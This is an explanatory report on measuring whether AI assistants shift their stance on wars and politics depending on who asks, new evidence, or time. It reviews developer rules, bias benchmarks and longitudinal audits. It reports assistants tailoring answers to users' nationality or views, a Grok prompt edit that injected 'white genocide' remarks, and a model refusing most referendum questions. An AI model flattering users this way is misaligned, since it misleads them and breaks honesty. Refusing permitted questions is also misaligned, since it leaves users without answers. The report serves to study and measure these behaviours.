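A rougher test still works for values, which is whether the same reason would have changed the answer for any user. The argument that a bad peace invites a second invasion is a reason, unlike a user's mention of being Polish. Users can also state their own values and ask what follows from them. The assistant could tell both a Pole and a Serb, "If you put sovereignty first, the case against the deal is strong," without contradicting itself. If it drops the condition for one of them and just says the case is strong, it is accommodating that user.

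An assistant that updates well can look inconsistent when a report is corrected. Suppose it answers 60% on Monday, 82% on Tuesday after the agency's report, and 60% again on Thursday after the agency withdraws the report. Each answer is right on the evidence available that day. The withdrawal removes the factor of 3, so the answer should return to 60%, and go lower only if the withdrawal brings new information. An assistant that had counted two copies of the report as separate evidence would still be at 93% after the original was withdrawn if the copies stayed online. First reports of a strike are often wrong, so an assistant should give them a lower ratio to begin with. With a ratio of 1.5 instead of 3, Tuesday's answer would have been 69%.

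Answers can also explain things differently without changing their stance. A schoolchild and a diplomat need different accounts of the same strike, and a Polish reader may want to know what the Polish government has said about it. One way to check the stance is to show both answers to somebody who does not know who asked, and ask them what probability each answer gives that A was responsible. If the two figures match, the assistant has changed only the explanation.

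A check like this can miss differences in emphasis. Suppose an assistant tells the Polish user mainly about Russian troops crossing the border and the Serbian user mainly about NATO's promises to Ukraine. Both answers reach the same cautious verdict and contain no false sentences, but the two readers may come away with opposite impressions. A stricter check is to compare the two answers. If one includes an important fact that the other leaves out, the tailoring has affected the substance.

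### Open to argument, or the same for everyone?

Bayes' rule requires an assistant to respond to evidence but does not settle how readily it should respond to users' arguments. The ideal of open-mindedness that Triedman and Shmatikov borrow from Mill rests on the claims that we have reason to trust a person's judgment only if that person has kept it open to criticism, and that anyone who silences an opinion assumes they are infallible. Both claims apply well to language models. An assistant's default view of a war comes from text that ends at some date and from choices a company made, and either can be wrong. If no argument could change that view, a mistake in it would recur in every conversation until the next release.

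The first argument for giving everyone the same answer is fairness. People in Warsaw and Belgrade who ask who fired a missile are owed the same information, and neither should get a different account by being more persistent. People who compare answers and find that they differ may also stop trusting both. An assistant that can be talked into things can mislead millions of people, far more than a friend with the same weakness could, in private conversations that nobody else can correct.

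The borrowing from Mill is weakest on that last point. Mill had in mind public discussion, where the other side can reply. In a chat, usually only one person is arguing, and that person has also chosen the evidence. A user determined to find an article blaming A will find one whether or not A is responsible, so the article is very weak evidence. Its likelihood ratio may be close to 1, even if the same article would have a ratio of 3 when found in a neutral search. A sensible assistant would therefore look for the other side's best evidence before changing its answer.

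Much of the disagreement disappears if "the same for everyone" means that the assistant weighs evidence the same way for every user. Answers should then differ only when users bring different evidence. A user who brings nothing still misses the good argument that somebody else made an hour earlier. That seems acceptable for events that are still unfolding, because an assistant that ignored new evidence would soon be wrong for everybody. Questions of value are different, because the argument that changes the answer is often just the one the user already found convincing. On those questions, a steady account of the main positions is more useful than a verdict that depends on who argued last.

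### What the developers' rules say

OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI announced the current version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. That version has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

The new text on agreeing with users warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or to a chance to think more carefully, but it should not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has made. On the missile question, this would mean giving the user from country B the evidence on both sides, including the parts they may not like, and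 leaving the conclusion to them.

The current Spec also has a new part on context, which, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), explains how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people intend and prefer. Mowshowitz summarises the advice as using a person's history without overgeneralising from it or overriding the details of the request, and working the information in silently or naturally where possible. This fits the distinction between form and substance, since a user's preference is a good reason to change how an answer is explained, but not the probability it gives. However, users who can't see that an assistant has used their history can't tell whether it changed the explanation or the probability.

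How easily a user can override a rule depends on its rank in OpenAI's "chain of command". Under the October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), users can override the lowest rank, "guidelines", implicitly, through background or contextual cues. Overriding a "user-level" default takes an explicit instruction from the user or from the developer of an application. In products such as ChatGPT, personalisation must never override anything above the guideline rank. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the early 2025 version, lists three relevant user-level defaults: assume an objective point of view, present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum, and don't be sycophantic.

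Under those rules, the assistant can set objectivity aside when a user asks for the best case for Poland's position, but not because the user mentions being Polish. The 2025 rule on sycophancy let the assistant sympathise with a user's reasons for a view but not change its stance solely to agree. Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions of the Spec and found that the chain of command was fundamentally unchanged and that the two versions were similar in practice.

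Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, puts more weight on character and less on rules, as Mowshowitz also notes. It says that Claude should by default be as reticent about contested politics as a professional who deals with the public. Claude should give balanced information, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, make the best case for most viewpoints when asked, and generally not volunteer political opinions. It should also stay accurate on sensitive topics, and not present an established fact as disputed for the sake of balance. The constitution also says that Claude should not be sycophantic or express more or less confidence than it has. The instruction about confidence is close to what Bayes' rule requires, because an assistant that goes from 60% to 75% for a user from country B is expressing confidence it has no grounds for.

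Both documents describe a company's aims. OpenAI conceded in the 2025 Spec that its production models did not yet fully reflect it, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented tests of how well the models follow it.

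## How consistency is measured

Small choices by the tester can create or hide a shift in stance, so asking an assistant a question twice and comparing the replies is not enough to tell whether it meets its developer's aims.

### Setting up the test

To test whether an assistant's answers about the war in Ukraine depend on who asks, a researcher first needs a fixed set of questions and a scale. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, scores answers from −2 to +2. On Ukraine, −2 means the answer sides wholly with Russia, +2 means it sides wholly with Ukraine, and 0 means it is balanced, ambivalent or noncommittal. The stance score is the average over many answers, reported with their spread because, as with Timoneda's speech regimes, a score in the middle can hide opposite answers. It is best to choose the questions before seeing any answers, because anyone who tries enough wordings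 will find one that makes the assistant look biased.

The researcher next measures the noise floor, using neutral rewordings of each question as well as word-for-word repeats. Some researchers avoid the repeats by setting the model's *temperature* to zero, so that it always picks the likeliest next piece of text instead of drawing at random. Barmettler did this in the Swiss study and acknowledged that the setting may not reflect how people use these models. A model that favours one answer by 51 to 49 looks perfectly steady at temperature zero, but ordinary users would get the other answer almost half the time.

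Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, measured the noise more fully than most. They gave the Political Compass Test to eight open models in 300 sampled combinations of language, instructions, answer format, order of options and other details. The weights of these models are public, so the researchers could read off the probability of each possible answer directly and did not need repeats. They split the variance of a model's score $C$ into two parts:

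$$\text{Var}[C] = \mathbb{E}_s\big[\text{Var}(C \mid s)\big] + \text{Var}_s\big(\mathbb{E}[C \mid s]\big)$$

Here $s$ is one way of asking. The first term is the variance that remains when the way of asking stays fixed, and the second is the variance that comes from changing it. The wording of the instructions, the language and the answer format all significantly affected the answers. Two teams that each used a single prompt could therefore report different politics for the same model.

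Debevc and colleagues also calculated the score of a model that ignores the propositions and always picks the first option. If that option is "Strongly Disagree", the model scores 4.36 points toward the authoritarian end of a scale from −10 to +10. Averaging over four arrangements of the options cancels this bias and gives the model a score of zero, but a genuinely centrist model also scores zero. The smallest model they tested, with 1 billion weights, scored exactly what a model that ignored the content would, so its apparent centrism probably means nothing.

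The researcher then uses *paired prompts*, two prompts that are identical except for one element, such as the user's country. Everything else has to stay the same, including the model version, the system prompt, any stored memory and the search results. Alternating the two prompts, instead of running all of one first, helps ensure that an unannounced update halfway through affects both.

Refusals should be counted separately because they can change the average even when no answer changes sides. Suppose half the answers to a neutral prompt score +1 and half score −1, for an average of 0. If mentioning a nationality makes the assistant refuse whenever it would have given a −1 answer, the average of the remaining answers rises to +1. Barmettler encountered a similar problem. A model from the French company Mistral voted yes on 17% of referendum proposals in German and 82% in Romansh, a Swiss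 language with about 60,000 regular speakers. But it refused 42% of the Romansh questions, and counting those refusals as no votes would lower the 82% to about 48%.

An LLM judge usually then scores the thousands of answers, and people can check a sample of its labels. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) asked models to react to politicians' posts on X. Two people checked the judge's labels, and a third settled their disagreements. The judge was right about 31 of 35 replies to a post and 28 of 35 comments on a quoted post. With so few cases, its true accuracy on comments could be from about 64% to 90%. Random errors mostly add noise, but errors that favour one side can make an unbiased assistant look biased. Neither the judge nor the people checking it should know who asked the question, because knowing that the user was Serbian, for example, may lead them to see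 a pro-Serbian slant that is not there.

A second judge can catch one-sided errors if its leanings differ from the first judge's. Chalkidis took a majority vote of three judge models, developed in China, Europe and the United States. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the level expected by chance), was 0.91 for one set of prompts and 0.82 for the other. Agreement was lowest on Russia and Ukraine, at 0.60 and 0.72, and the Chinese model differed most from the other two. Chalkidis did not compare the judges with human readers, so a lean shared by all three would go unnoticed.

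### Two users from opposite sides

Countries A and B are in dispute, and a scale rates the assistant's answers from −2 (sides with B) to +2 (sides with A). The answers score 0.2 for a neutral prompt, 0.5 for a user from A, and 0.3 for a user from B.

Someone who tested only the user from A would report accommodation of 0.3. That would be too hasty, because the user from B also got an answer closer to A's side. The scores can be split into a part that both users share and a directional part:

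$$\text{shared} = \frac{0.5 + 0.3}{2} - 0.2 = 0.2 \qquad\qquad \text{directional} = \frac{0.5 - 0.3}{2} = 0.1$$

Adding a persona raises the answer by 0.2 on average, from 0.2 to 0.4. The user's side then shifts it by only 0.1, up to 0.5 for the user from A and down to 0.3 for the user from B.

These three scores are not enough to explain the shared part. Stating any nationality may change the assistant's answers, or the effect may be specific to A and B. Adding a third persona from a country with no stake in the dispute would help distinguish these explanations. If a user from Uruguay gets 0.4, mentioning any nationality seems to add 0.2. If that user gets 0.2, the same as the neutral prompt, the shared part is specific to A and B.

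Whether a directional part of 0.1 is worth reporting depends on how much the measurement varies by chance. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 0.5, 25 answers to each version of the prompt give the directional part a standard error of 0.07, so 0.1 could easily be chance. With 100 answers to each, the standard error is 0.035, and 0.1 is nearly three standard errors from zero. The answers should also cover many questions, because 100 answers to one question are little evidence of how the assistant handles other questions.

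### Before and after an event

The same scale can show how much of a change comes from search. Suppose the researcher asks about the dispute in the week before a major event and again in the week after, both with web search and without it:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With search | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Without search | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Without search, the assistant has no record of the event unless the prompt mentions it. The rise of 0.1 must therefore come from something else, such as chance, an edited system prompt or a quiet model update. Subtracting it from the rise with search leaves 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, which the researcher can put down to search. Economists call this method *difference in differences*, and it needs several assumptions:

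- Both versions really did score 0.2 before the event. If the version with search had already scored 0.4, its rise would be only 0.3, and search would account for only 0.2 of it.
- Whatever else changed that week affected both versions equally. A new system prompt telling the assistant which news outlets to trust would break this assumption, because it matters only when search is on.
- The search system itself worked the same way in both weeks. Otherwise the 0.4 could reflect a new ranking of old articles.
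- Neither version was refusing more often than before, or so close to +2 that it had no room to rise.

One good check is to save the first week's articles and give them to the assistant again in the second week. If the new articles caused the change, the score should fall back to about 0.3. Daily readings over several weeks, like those Vasilyev collected, would also show whether the two versions normally change together.

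This estimate combines four averages, so it is noisier than the comparison of two users. With a standard deviation of 0.5 and 100 answers in each cell of the table, its standard error is 0.1. A change of 0.4 that comes from search may still be warranted, for example if investigators published strong evidence that week.

### What the developers test

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 prompts on 100 topics, which the company took from American party platforms and cultural disputes. Each topic has one neutral prompt, two liberal ones and two conservative ones. Each pair has a mildly slanted prompt and an emotionally charged one. On immigration, the neutral prompt is a question about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The charged conservative prompt begins "Our country is being invaded".

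GPT-5 grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It checks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it with charged language, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully than the other, and refusing without good reason. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Answers to neutral and mildly slanted prompts were close to objective by this standard. Charged prompts produced moderate bias, and strongly charged liberal ones had the largest effect.

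OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. The figure is low partly because people rarely ask politically slanted questions, as the company says. The rate among political answers, which matters more to someone asking about a war, could be much higher. The grader also scores each answer separately, so the test measures how far answers depart from OpenAI's idea of objectivity but doesn't directly compare the answers given to a liberal and a conservative. The company began with American English and left out web search, so the scores are weak evidence of how ChatGPT handles international news.

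Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares models' answers to 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The two prompts in each pair approach a topic from opposing political perspectives. The tasks include persuasive essays, stories, jokes, analysis and questions about what the model would support. The main measure is *even-handedness*, the share of pairs in which both answers are similarly helpful, detailed and well supported. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

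This is a good test of whether an assistant helps both sides equally, but not of whether the assistant's stance stays the same. A model that writes equally strong essays for both sides should get full marks, because that is what the users requested, but a model that tells a Democrat and a Republican with equal enthusiasm that they are right could also score well. Anthropic's separate measure of how often answers acknowledge opposing views should catch some of this. The highest score on that measure was only 46%, for Claude Opus 4.1. Anthropic also counted refusals, which ranged from almost none for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4.

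The comparison between companies needs some caution too. Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one, and Anthropic says system prompts can appreciably affect even-handedness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded all the answers, including its own. GPT-5 agreed with its verdicts on even-handedness 92% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 94%, while agreement in a similar exercise with human graders was 85%. Anthropic is right to take this as a sign that models grade more consistently than people, but models can also agree because they make the same mistakes.

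The graders disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, which covers a sample of 250 prompts, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer politely avoided the request, for example by only saying that the issue is complex. When Claude was the grader, it failed such pairs. Llama's score of 66% therefore depends partly on how a grader treats evasive answers.

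Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both are close to the earlier Claude scores and to the maximum, so the test has little room to show further improvement. Anthropic is also working with three outside organisations on a broader review of how its models handle free expression, including political conversations. The 2025 test used single questions, mostly about American politics, and the company said it had not assessed international contexts.

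People could replace the language model as judge. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, proposes asking people on each side of an issue whether an answer represents their view fairly. The best answer is the one with the highest level of approval that all sides reach at once. This avoids the model's leanings, but it could go wrong on wars. If an investigation has established who fired a missile, people on the guilty side may approve only of an answer that calls the matter disputed. Such an answer would be *false balance*, which means treating an established fact as disputed.

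### Questionnaires against real votes

Even a careful procedure can produce different results when the questions change. Barmettler gave 66 models the Smartvote questionnaire, which helps Swiss voters find candidates who share their views, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. The study then had nine leading models vote on 48 referendums held from March 2021 to March 2026. Eight gave usable results. The ninth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused to answer 98% of the questions in the main version of the test, which included a short official summary of each proposal in German.

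For each of the eight models, Barmettler calculated the correlation between how far right a party is and how much the model agreed with it. The correlation averaged −0.77 on the questionnaire, so agreement generally fell from left to right. It averaged +0.34 on the referendums, where most models agreed most with Die Mitte, a centrist party. Models agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but 22 points less on the referendums.

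Barmettler's preferred explanation is that models may support progressive principles but answer more cautiously when given a specific bill. Left-wing parties more often recommend change, so a model that rejects most proposals will disagree with them whatever its political leaning. Grok fits this description well, voting yes on only 3 of the 48 proposals and rejecting 91% of those where a yes was progressive and 94% of those where a yes was conservative.

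The questionnaire and the referendums also covered different issues, which could change the party a model agrees with most. GPT-5.4 voted with the majority of Swiss voters on 97.9% of the referendums, so models may also have remembered the results from their training text. Barmettler argues that remembering the winners would not explain the move toward the centre, but it could if centrist parties are usually on the winning side. Models with enough data showed no significant drop in agreement with voters on referendums held after their release, which is evidence against remembering, though the samples were small.

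This shows that a left lean on a questionnaire is weak evidence of how a model will judge a specific policy. The questionnaire is even less informative for world affairs, because foreign policy and security were among the four policy areas, out of 13, in which the models showed no significant left lean.

### Template prompts against model-written ones

Chalkidis tested how prompt construction affects answers about three conflicts and three policy issues. One set of 2,700 prompts came from templates such as "What is your opinion on [X]?", with X replaced by a phrase for the topic and the user's stance. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote another 2,700, using real messages from chat logs as examples. Both sets included requests for information, opinions and help with writing, from neutral users and from users on each side.

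The table shows GPT-5.4 mini's average scores on requests for information. Positive scores favour Ukraine, the Palestinians and Iran. The last column uses the same calculation as the example of countries A and B.

| Conflict | Prompts | Neutral user | Pro-Russian, pro-Israeli or pro-US user | Pro-Ukrainian, pro-Palestinian or pro-Iranian user | Directional part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia and Ukraine | Template | 0.79 | 0.96 | 1.84 | 0.44 |
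| Russia and Ukraine | Model-written | 0.06 | 0.10 | 1.15 | 0.53 |
| Israel and Palestine | Template | 0.00 | −0.08 | 1.06 | 0.57 |
| Israel and Palestine | Model-written | 0.02 | −0.12 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| US/Israel and Iran | Template | −0.06 | −0.06 | 1.16 | 0.61 |
| US/Israel and Iran | Model-written | 0.00 | −0.04 | 0.23 | 0.14 |

The model seems to clearly favour Ukraine when given neutral templates, but almost perfectly balanced when given neutral model-written prompts. Across all six topics and three kinds of request, answers to the neutral templates averaged 0.48 points from the middle of the scale, compared with 0.07 for the model-written prompts. Climate change and the war in Ukraine accounted for 85% of the difference between the two sets.

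Chalkidis blames the phrases inserted into the templates. The neutral phrase for Ukraine was "the Russian invasion and action in Ukraine". People who labelled the prompts tended to read phrases about one country's invasion of another, or its strikes, as taking sides against the attacker, and the model may have done the same. But Russia did invade Ukraine, and many people with no strong view would use the word "invasion", so a prompt that avoids it is not obviously more neutral.

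On the other two conflicts, templates and model-written prompts gave similar results for neutral requests for information, but the directional part was roughly three to four times larger with templates. A researcher who used only one type of prompt could conclude that GPT-5.4 mini readily adapts to users' views on Iran (with templates) or that it hardly does (with model-written prompts).

The table also shows a limit of splitting shifts into two parts. On Ukraine, with the model-written prompts, the model moved a long way toward pro-Ukrainian users and hardly at all toward pro-Russian ones. Chalkidis concludes that the model accommodates users mainly in the direction it already leans. The shared part of 0.57 alone could be misread as showing that any slant pushes the answer toward Ukraine, so the separate scores should always appear alongside the split.

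Three people ranked the prompts by how likely a real person would be to type them. The model-written prompts had an average rank of 1.26, close to the 1.25 for real prompts and better than the 1.53 for templates. However, a single model wrote the whole set, so it may reflect that model's particular way of imitating neutral and partisan users. Chalkidis tested GPT-5.4 mini and Grok 4.3 and found similar patterns. The tests did not include the system prompts, web search and memory that people get in the consumer products.

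### Direct questions against replies to politicians

Osman and colleagues relied even less on questionnaires. Their benchmark has 4,600 posts by about 200 politicians in 23 countries, with 100 posts from the ruling side and 100 from the opposition in each country. For each post, a model answers five multiple-choice questions about its stance, writes a reply to the politician, and writes a comment to go with a quotation of the post.

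A test of how well these methods agreed used Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, and 2,000 posts from ten countries. For 73% of the posts, at least four of the five multiple-choice answers matched. Among those posts, the multiple-choice answers, the reply and the comment all expressed the same stance only 48.9% of the time, which is about 36% of all 2,000 posts.

Some of the measured disagreement is not real inconsistency. Two people reviewed 30 cases of disagreement, covering 90 responses, and found that the judge had mislabeled only three responses. In 22 responses, the model agreed or disagreed weakly or with qualifications. Ten missed the main point of the post, nine cited too little information, and five were refusals. All five refusals were answers to multiple-choice questions, and the models that refused still wrote replies.

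Consistency scores also depend on how neutral answers are treated. Agreement among the five multiple-choice answers was 60.8% for the version of Gemma that had only been pretrained, and 49.5% after instruction tuning. The tuned model gave neutral answers far more often, 22.1% of the time against 3.1%. It moved in and out of neutrality more often but was no more likely to switch sides. When Osman and colleagues left out the neutral and "not sure" answers, agreement was nearly equal for the two versions, at 67.8% and 68.2%.

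For their main results, the researchers kept only posts on which a model's stance was reasonably consistent across the three methods. GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, supported 4% of posts from Russia's ruling party and opposed 17%. It supported 42% of posts from the Russian opposition and opposed 2%. The model took no consistent side on the other 79% of the ruling party's posts, so a user could easily get a different stance on one of those by asking in a different way.

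## Do answers shift over time and around news events?

Comparing an assistant's answers before and after an event can show the event's effect only if little else changed in between. Three research teams measured how much answers change anyway by repeatedly asking commercial models the same political questions over one to eight months. All three found that answers changed, usually slightly. The sudden changes they could match to something usually coincided with a change to the model or the service around it.

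### A survey through the 2024 election

*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) established the basic design for this research. From 23 July to 12 November 2024, the researchers gave 12 models the same survey almost every day. They wrote 573 questions and asked each one in 22 ways, for a total of 12,606 prompts. Some versions began with "I am a Republican", for example, and others ended with "Explain your reasoning". They added 32 questions from standard tests of arithmetic, general knowledge and medicine.

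The researchers sorted the election questions by whether events should affect the answer. For 158 of them, such as what the debate over healthcare was about before 2024, a model should give the same answer in July and in November, so news is a poor explanation for any change. For the other 415, such as which candidate voters trust on the economy, the right answer could change with the campaign. The questions unrelated to the election help distinguish an update to the whole model, which should affect those answers too, from a new election safeguard, which should not.

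Eight of the models had no internet access. Perplexity's model had built-in web search, and the researchers created three more models with search by connecting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.0 Pro to Google. These three therefore took the survey both with and without search.

To compare thousands of free-form answers, Cen and colleagues turned each one into an *embedding*, a list of 384 numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings. They then measured how far each day's answer was from the average answer to that question:

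$$d_t = 1 - \frac{\mathbf{u}_t \cdot \bar{\mathbf{u}}}{\lVert \mathbf{u}_t \rVert \, \lVert \bar{\mathbf{u}} \rVert}$$

Here $\mathbf{u}_t$ is the embedding of the answer on day $t$ and $\bar{\mathbf{u}}$ is the average embedding over the whole period. A distance of 0 means the two vectors point in the same direction. The distance measures change in the text, not in stance, since changing one name can reverse an answer's position.

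Even the models without internet access changed their answers, some gradually and some suddenly. The clearest sudden changes came on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. The 2 October change appeared only in GPT-4o, and OpenAI had replaced the version behind that name at that time. The researchers found no explanation for the other two.

The step on 3 September appeared in several Claude and GPT models at once. Two rival companies are unlikely to have changed their models on the same day, and the researchers had asked Anthropic for a fixed, dated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models affected. The survey's Perplexity model also changed version on 3 September. An edit to the researchers' own querying software may therefore have caused at least that step.

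Most of these changes would not matter to a user. When asked how men and women would vote, Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically declined with "It's not possible to accurately predict" before 3 September and with "I apologize, but I cannot predict" afterwards. A few changes had more substance. On 23 September, when predicting an exit poll on Kamala Harris, the same model described her rating as unfavourable overall. A day later it wrote instead of the challenges she faced in public perception. A reader might notice the softer tone, but the change is far smaller than a reversal of position.

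The answers also varied from day to day with no pattern, although the researchers had set the temperature to zero for the models without search. When asked for recent stories about Joe Biden, Gemini 1.0 Pro, which had no access to the news, wrote about the investigation of his son one day and about classified documents and his age on another. Temperature zero evidently does not remove all randomness from a commercial service. Vasilyev cites work by Atıl and colleagues in which accuracy varied by up to 15% between repeated runs at that setting.

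Models with search often varied more than the same models without it, but truncated answers make the comparison less informative. In the days before 15 September, Gemini with search reported that polls favoured Harris on the economy. In the following days, it sometimes reported that voters were split. Without search, it kept referring to an unnamed "Democratic candidate". To save money, Cen and colleagues cut off every answer after 128 tokens (roughly 100 words), and many models with search used up that space before they reached the answer. This is probably why Claude 3.5 Sonnet looked steadier with search than without it. An abrupt change in GPT-4o's answers with search in mid-October may also reflect a rise in unfinished answers.

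One part of the study compares answers before and after a single event, the Democrats' nomination of Harris on 5 August. The researchers asked which candidate was the most competent, honest, divisive and so on. Biden's share of nearly every trait fell after the nomination. On likability, most of his loss went to Harris, and on competence, most of it went to Trump. Cen and colleagues say that this is not a causal analysis. One good reason to agree is that eight of the 11 models they averaged over could not have known about the nomination.

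### A month of asking the same chatbots

Cen and colleagues queried the models through programming interfaces because the chat products limited the number of questions and adapted to earlier chats. Vasilyev used the ordinary chat products but asked far fewer questions. Twice a day from 13 September to 12 October 2026, Vasilyev opened fresh temporary chats and gave the same two lists of questions to five configurations: Mistral's chatbot, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two effort settings.

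The first list had 40 actions by US administrations from Obama's to Trump's second. The chatbot had to score each from −5 to +5 for its effect on the American population over 50 years, state its confidence and give a short reason. The second list had 15 hypothetical reforms, such as abolishing the electoral college, which the chatbot had to score from 1 to 5. The audit collected 16,500 judgments in total.

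| Two scores for the same presidential action | Average difference in points |
|---|---|
| Same chatbot, same day | 0.27 to 0.39 (Mistral 0.55) |
| Same chatbot, 25 days apart | 0.46 to 0.62 (Mistral about 1.0) |
| Different chatbots, same day | 0.67 to 0.88 (the two Opus settings 0.38) |

The first row shows how much the scores vary by chance, since the chatbot received an identical prompt twice in a row. The second row includes that variation, so it overstates the lasting change. It also doesn't show direction, so a chatbot that raised half its scores and lowered the other half would show as much drift as one that moved every score toward one party by the same amount.

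Much of the gap between the first two rows appears within a day. For every chatbot, scores from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than scores from the same day. The order of the items is a likelier cause than the news, because Vasilyev shuffled the list every night and used the same order for both runs of a day, and one more day of news should hardly affect a judgment of the Affordable Care Act. How far an item moved in the list made little difference, so it seems that a new order shifts the scores slightly by changing the prompt as a whole.

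The design cannot fully separate the effect of the new order from the effect of a day passing. Using two different orders on the same day would have separated them. For every model except Mistral, the difference grew by only another 0.06 to 0.14 points in the 24 days after the overnight jump. That rise is the audit's best estimate of slow drift.

In 4.3% of same-day comparisons between two different configurations, one rated an action good for the country and the other rated it bad. Gemini's own paired runs conflicted in this way almost as often, in nearly 4% of cases, while those of the Claude models did so in less than 1%. Agreement was weaker on the most divisive actions. For example, Biden's expanded admission of migrants and asylum seekers got a positive score in 54% of answers, a negative score in 29% and zero in the rest.

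All five configurations ranked the administrations in the same order: Obama's (+2.65 on average), Biden's (+2.04), Trump's first (−0.67) and Trump's second (−2.95). The chatbots' agreement doesn't show that they are right, and Claude Opus 5 helped choose the 40 actions.

These results are weak evidence about how assistants answer during a fast-moving war, even though the list of actions includes arming Ukraine, enlarging NATO and capturing Nicolás Maduro. The newest action was more than half a year old when the audit began, and most were covered in the models' training text. The prompt was only about each action's effect on the United States over a 50-year period. A month of news should barely change such a judgment, so answers should stay steady. In the month after an invasion, important facts arrive every day, and an assistant whose answers stayed within half a point might be ignoring them.

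Random variation may also be larger on war questions. Vasilyev cites a 2024 audit in which Makhortykh and colleagues gave three chatbots prompts based on Russian disinformation about Ukraine. When they repeated a prompt in new chats, the accuracy of the answers differed for up to 53% of the prompts. Those chatbots are old now, and the audit measured accuracy rather than stance, but it is direct evidence about a war and looks much less reassuring than the scores for American presidents.

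### When the service changes

The most useful part of Vasilyev's audit for anyone studying news events may be the three occasions when a chatbot changed for other reasons.

Claude Sonnet 5 usually gave January 2026 as its knowledge cutoff when Vasilyev asked, but on six days in September it gave August 2026. On those days its comments were 16% longer, and it scored the hypothetical reforms as less important (3.41 instead of 3.67) and less contested. Its scores for presidential actions hardly changed. On one day in the middle of this period it gave January again, and its comment length and contestedness scores also went back. A different model or configuration probably answered under the same name on the six days.

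Mistral moved Vasilyev's account to a new version of its product on 27 September. The visible signs were a renamed privacy mode and, a day later, a missing menu option. Mistral's average absolute score for presidential actions fell from 3.20 to 2.50, and its confidence fell by about a point. Its scores also moved 40% closer to the other chatbots' average. The change lasted for the rest of the month and accounts for most of Mistral's apparent drift in the table above.

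On five days between 15 and 21 September, Claude Opus 5's scores moved toward zero for all four administrations, at both effort settings, and the model gave no sign of the change. It called an action neutral in 8% of cases at one setting and 14% at the other, compared with at most 2.5% on other days. The shift ended on 22 September, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Anthropic's published system prompt for Opus 5 did not change during the month, and Vasilyev does not know the cause. He found the five unusual days by looking through the data, which can make a pattern seem stronger than it is, but simply splitting the data at the release date also gives a statistically significant difference on 11 of 12 measures.

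Suppose a ceasefire had begun on the morning of 22 September. Someone who asked Opus 5 about past presidents the day before and again that afternoon would have seen its judgments become much firmer, and might well have attributed the change to the ceasefire. Repeating the question a hundred times on each day would not have exposed the mistake, because the change was real but had a different cause. Asking another company's chatbot would have helped, as would several weeks of earlier answers.

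In May 2025, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. The cause was an edited prompt, which broke xAI's own policies, according to the company statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. White South Africans were in the news because President Trump was granting some of them asylum at the time, as *Grok 'white genocide' rant due to unauthorized prompt change* points out, but the news can't explain Grok's behaviour. An assistant that was merely following the headlines would have changed only its answers about South Africa.

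It was the second such episode that year. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) reports that in February, Grok briefly censored sources that described Elon Musk and Trump as spreading misinformation, and an xAI co-founder blamed an employee's unapproved edit. After the May episode, xAI promised stricter checks on prompt changes, a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock, and publication of its system prompts. Published prompts let outsiders see when an edit was made and compare it with a change in the answers. They would not have helped with Opus 5, because its published prompt stayed the same throughout.

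### Thirty-six weeks

In *Changing Tunes*, Nogueira, Große Perdekamp and colleagues (2026) followed ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for 36 weeks, long enough to show a slow trend that a month of testing would miss. Every week they asked 200 questions on 12 political topics, which they derived from real changes in regulation. The answers stayed generally neutral but drifted to the right. The drift was small overall, larger for some topics and models, and often coincided with the release of a new version. The models also hedged more over time.

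More hedging can look like a shift to the right. Suppose 20% of a model's answers lean left, scoring −1, and the rest are neutral, scoring 0, so the average is −0.2. If the model starts to hedge on half of the left-leaning answers, the average rises to −0.1, although no answer leans right. The average alone does not show whether this happened in the 36 weeks, because it does not separate answers that became neutral from answers that crossed the centre.

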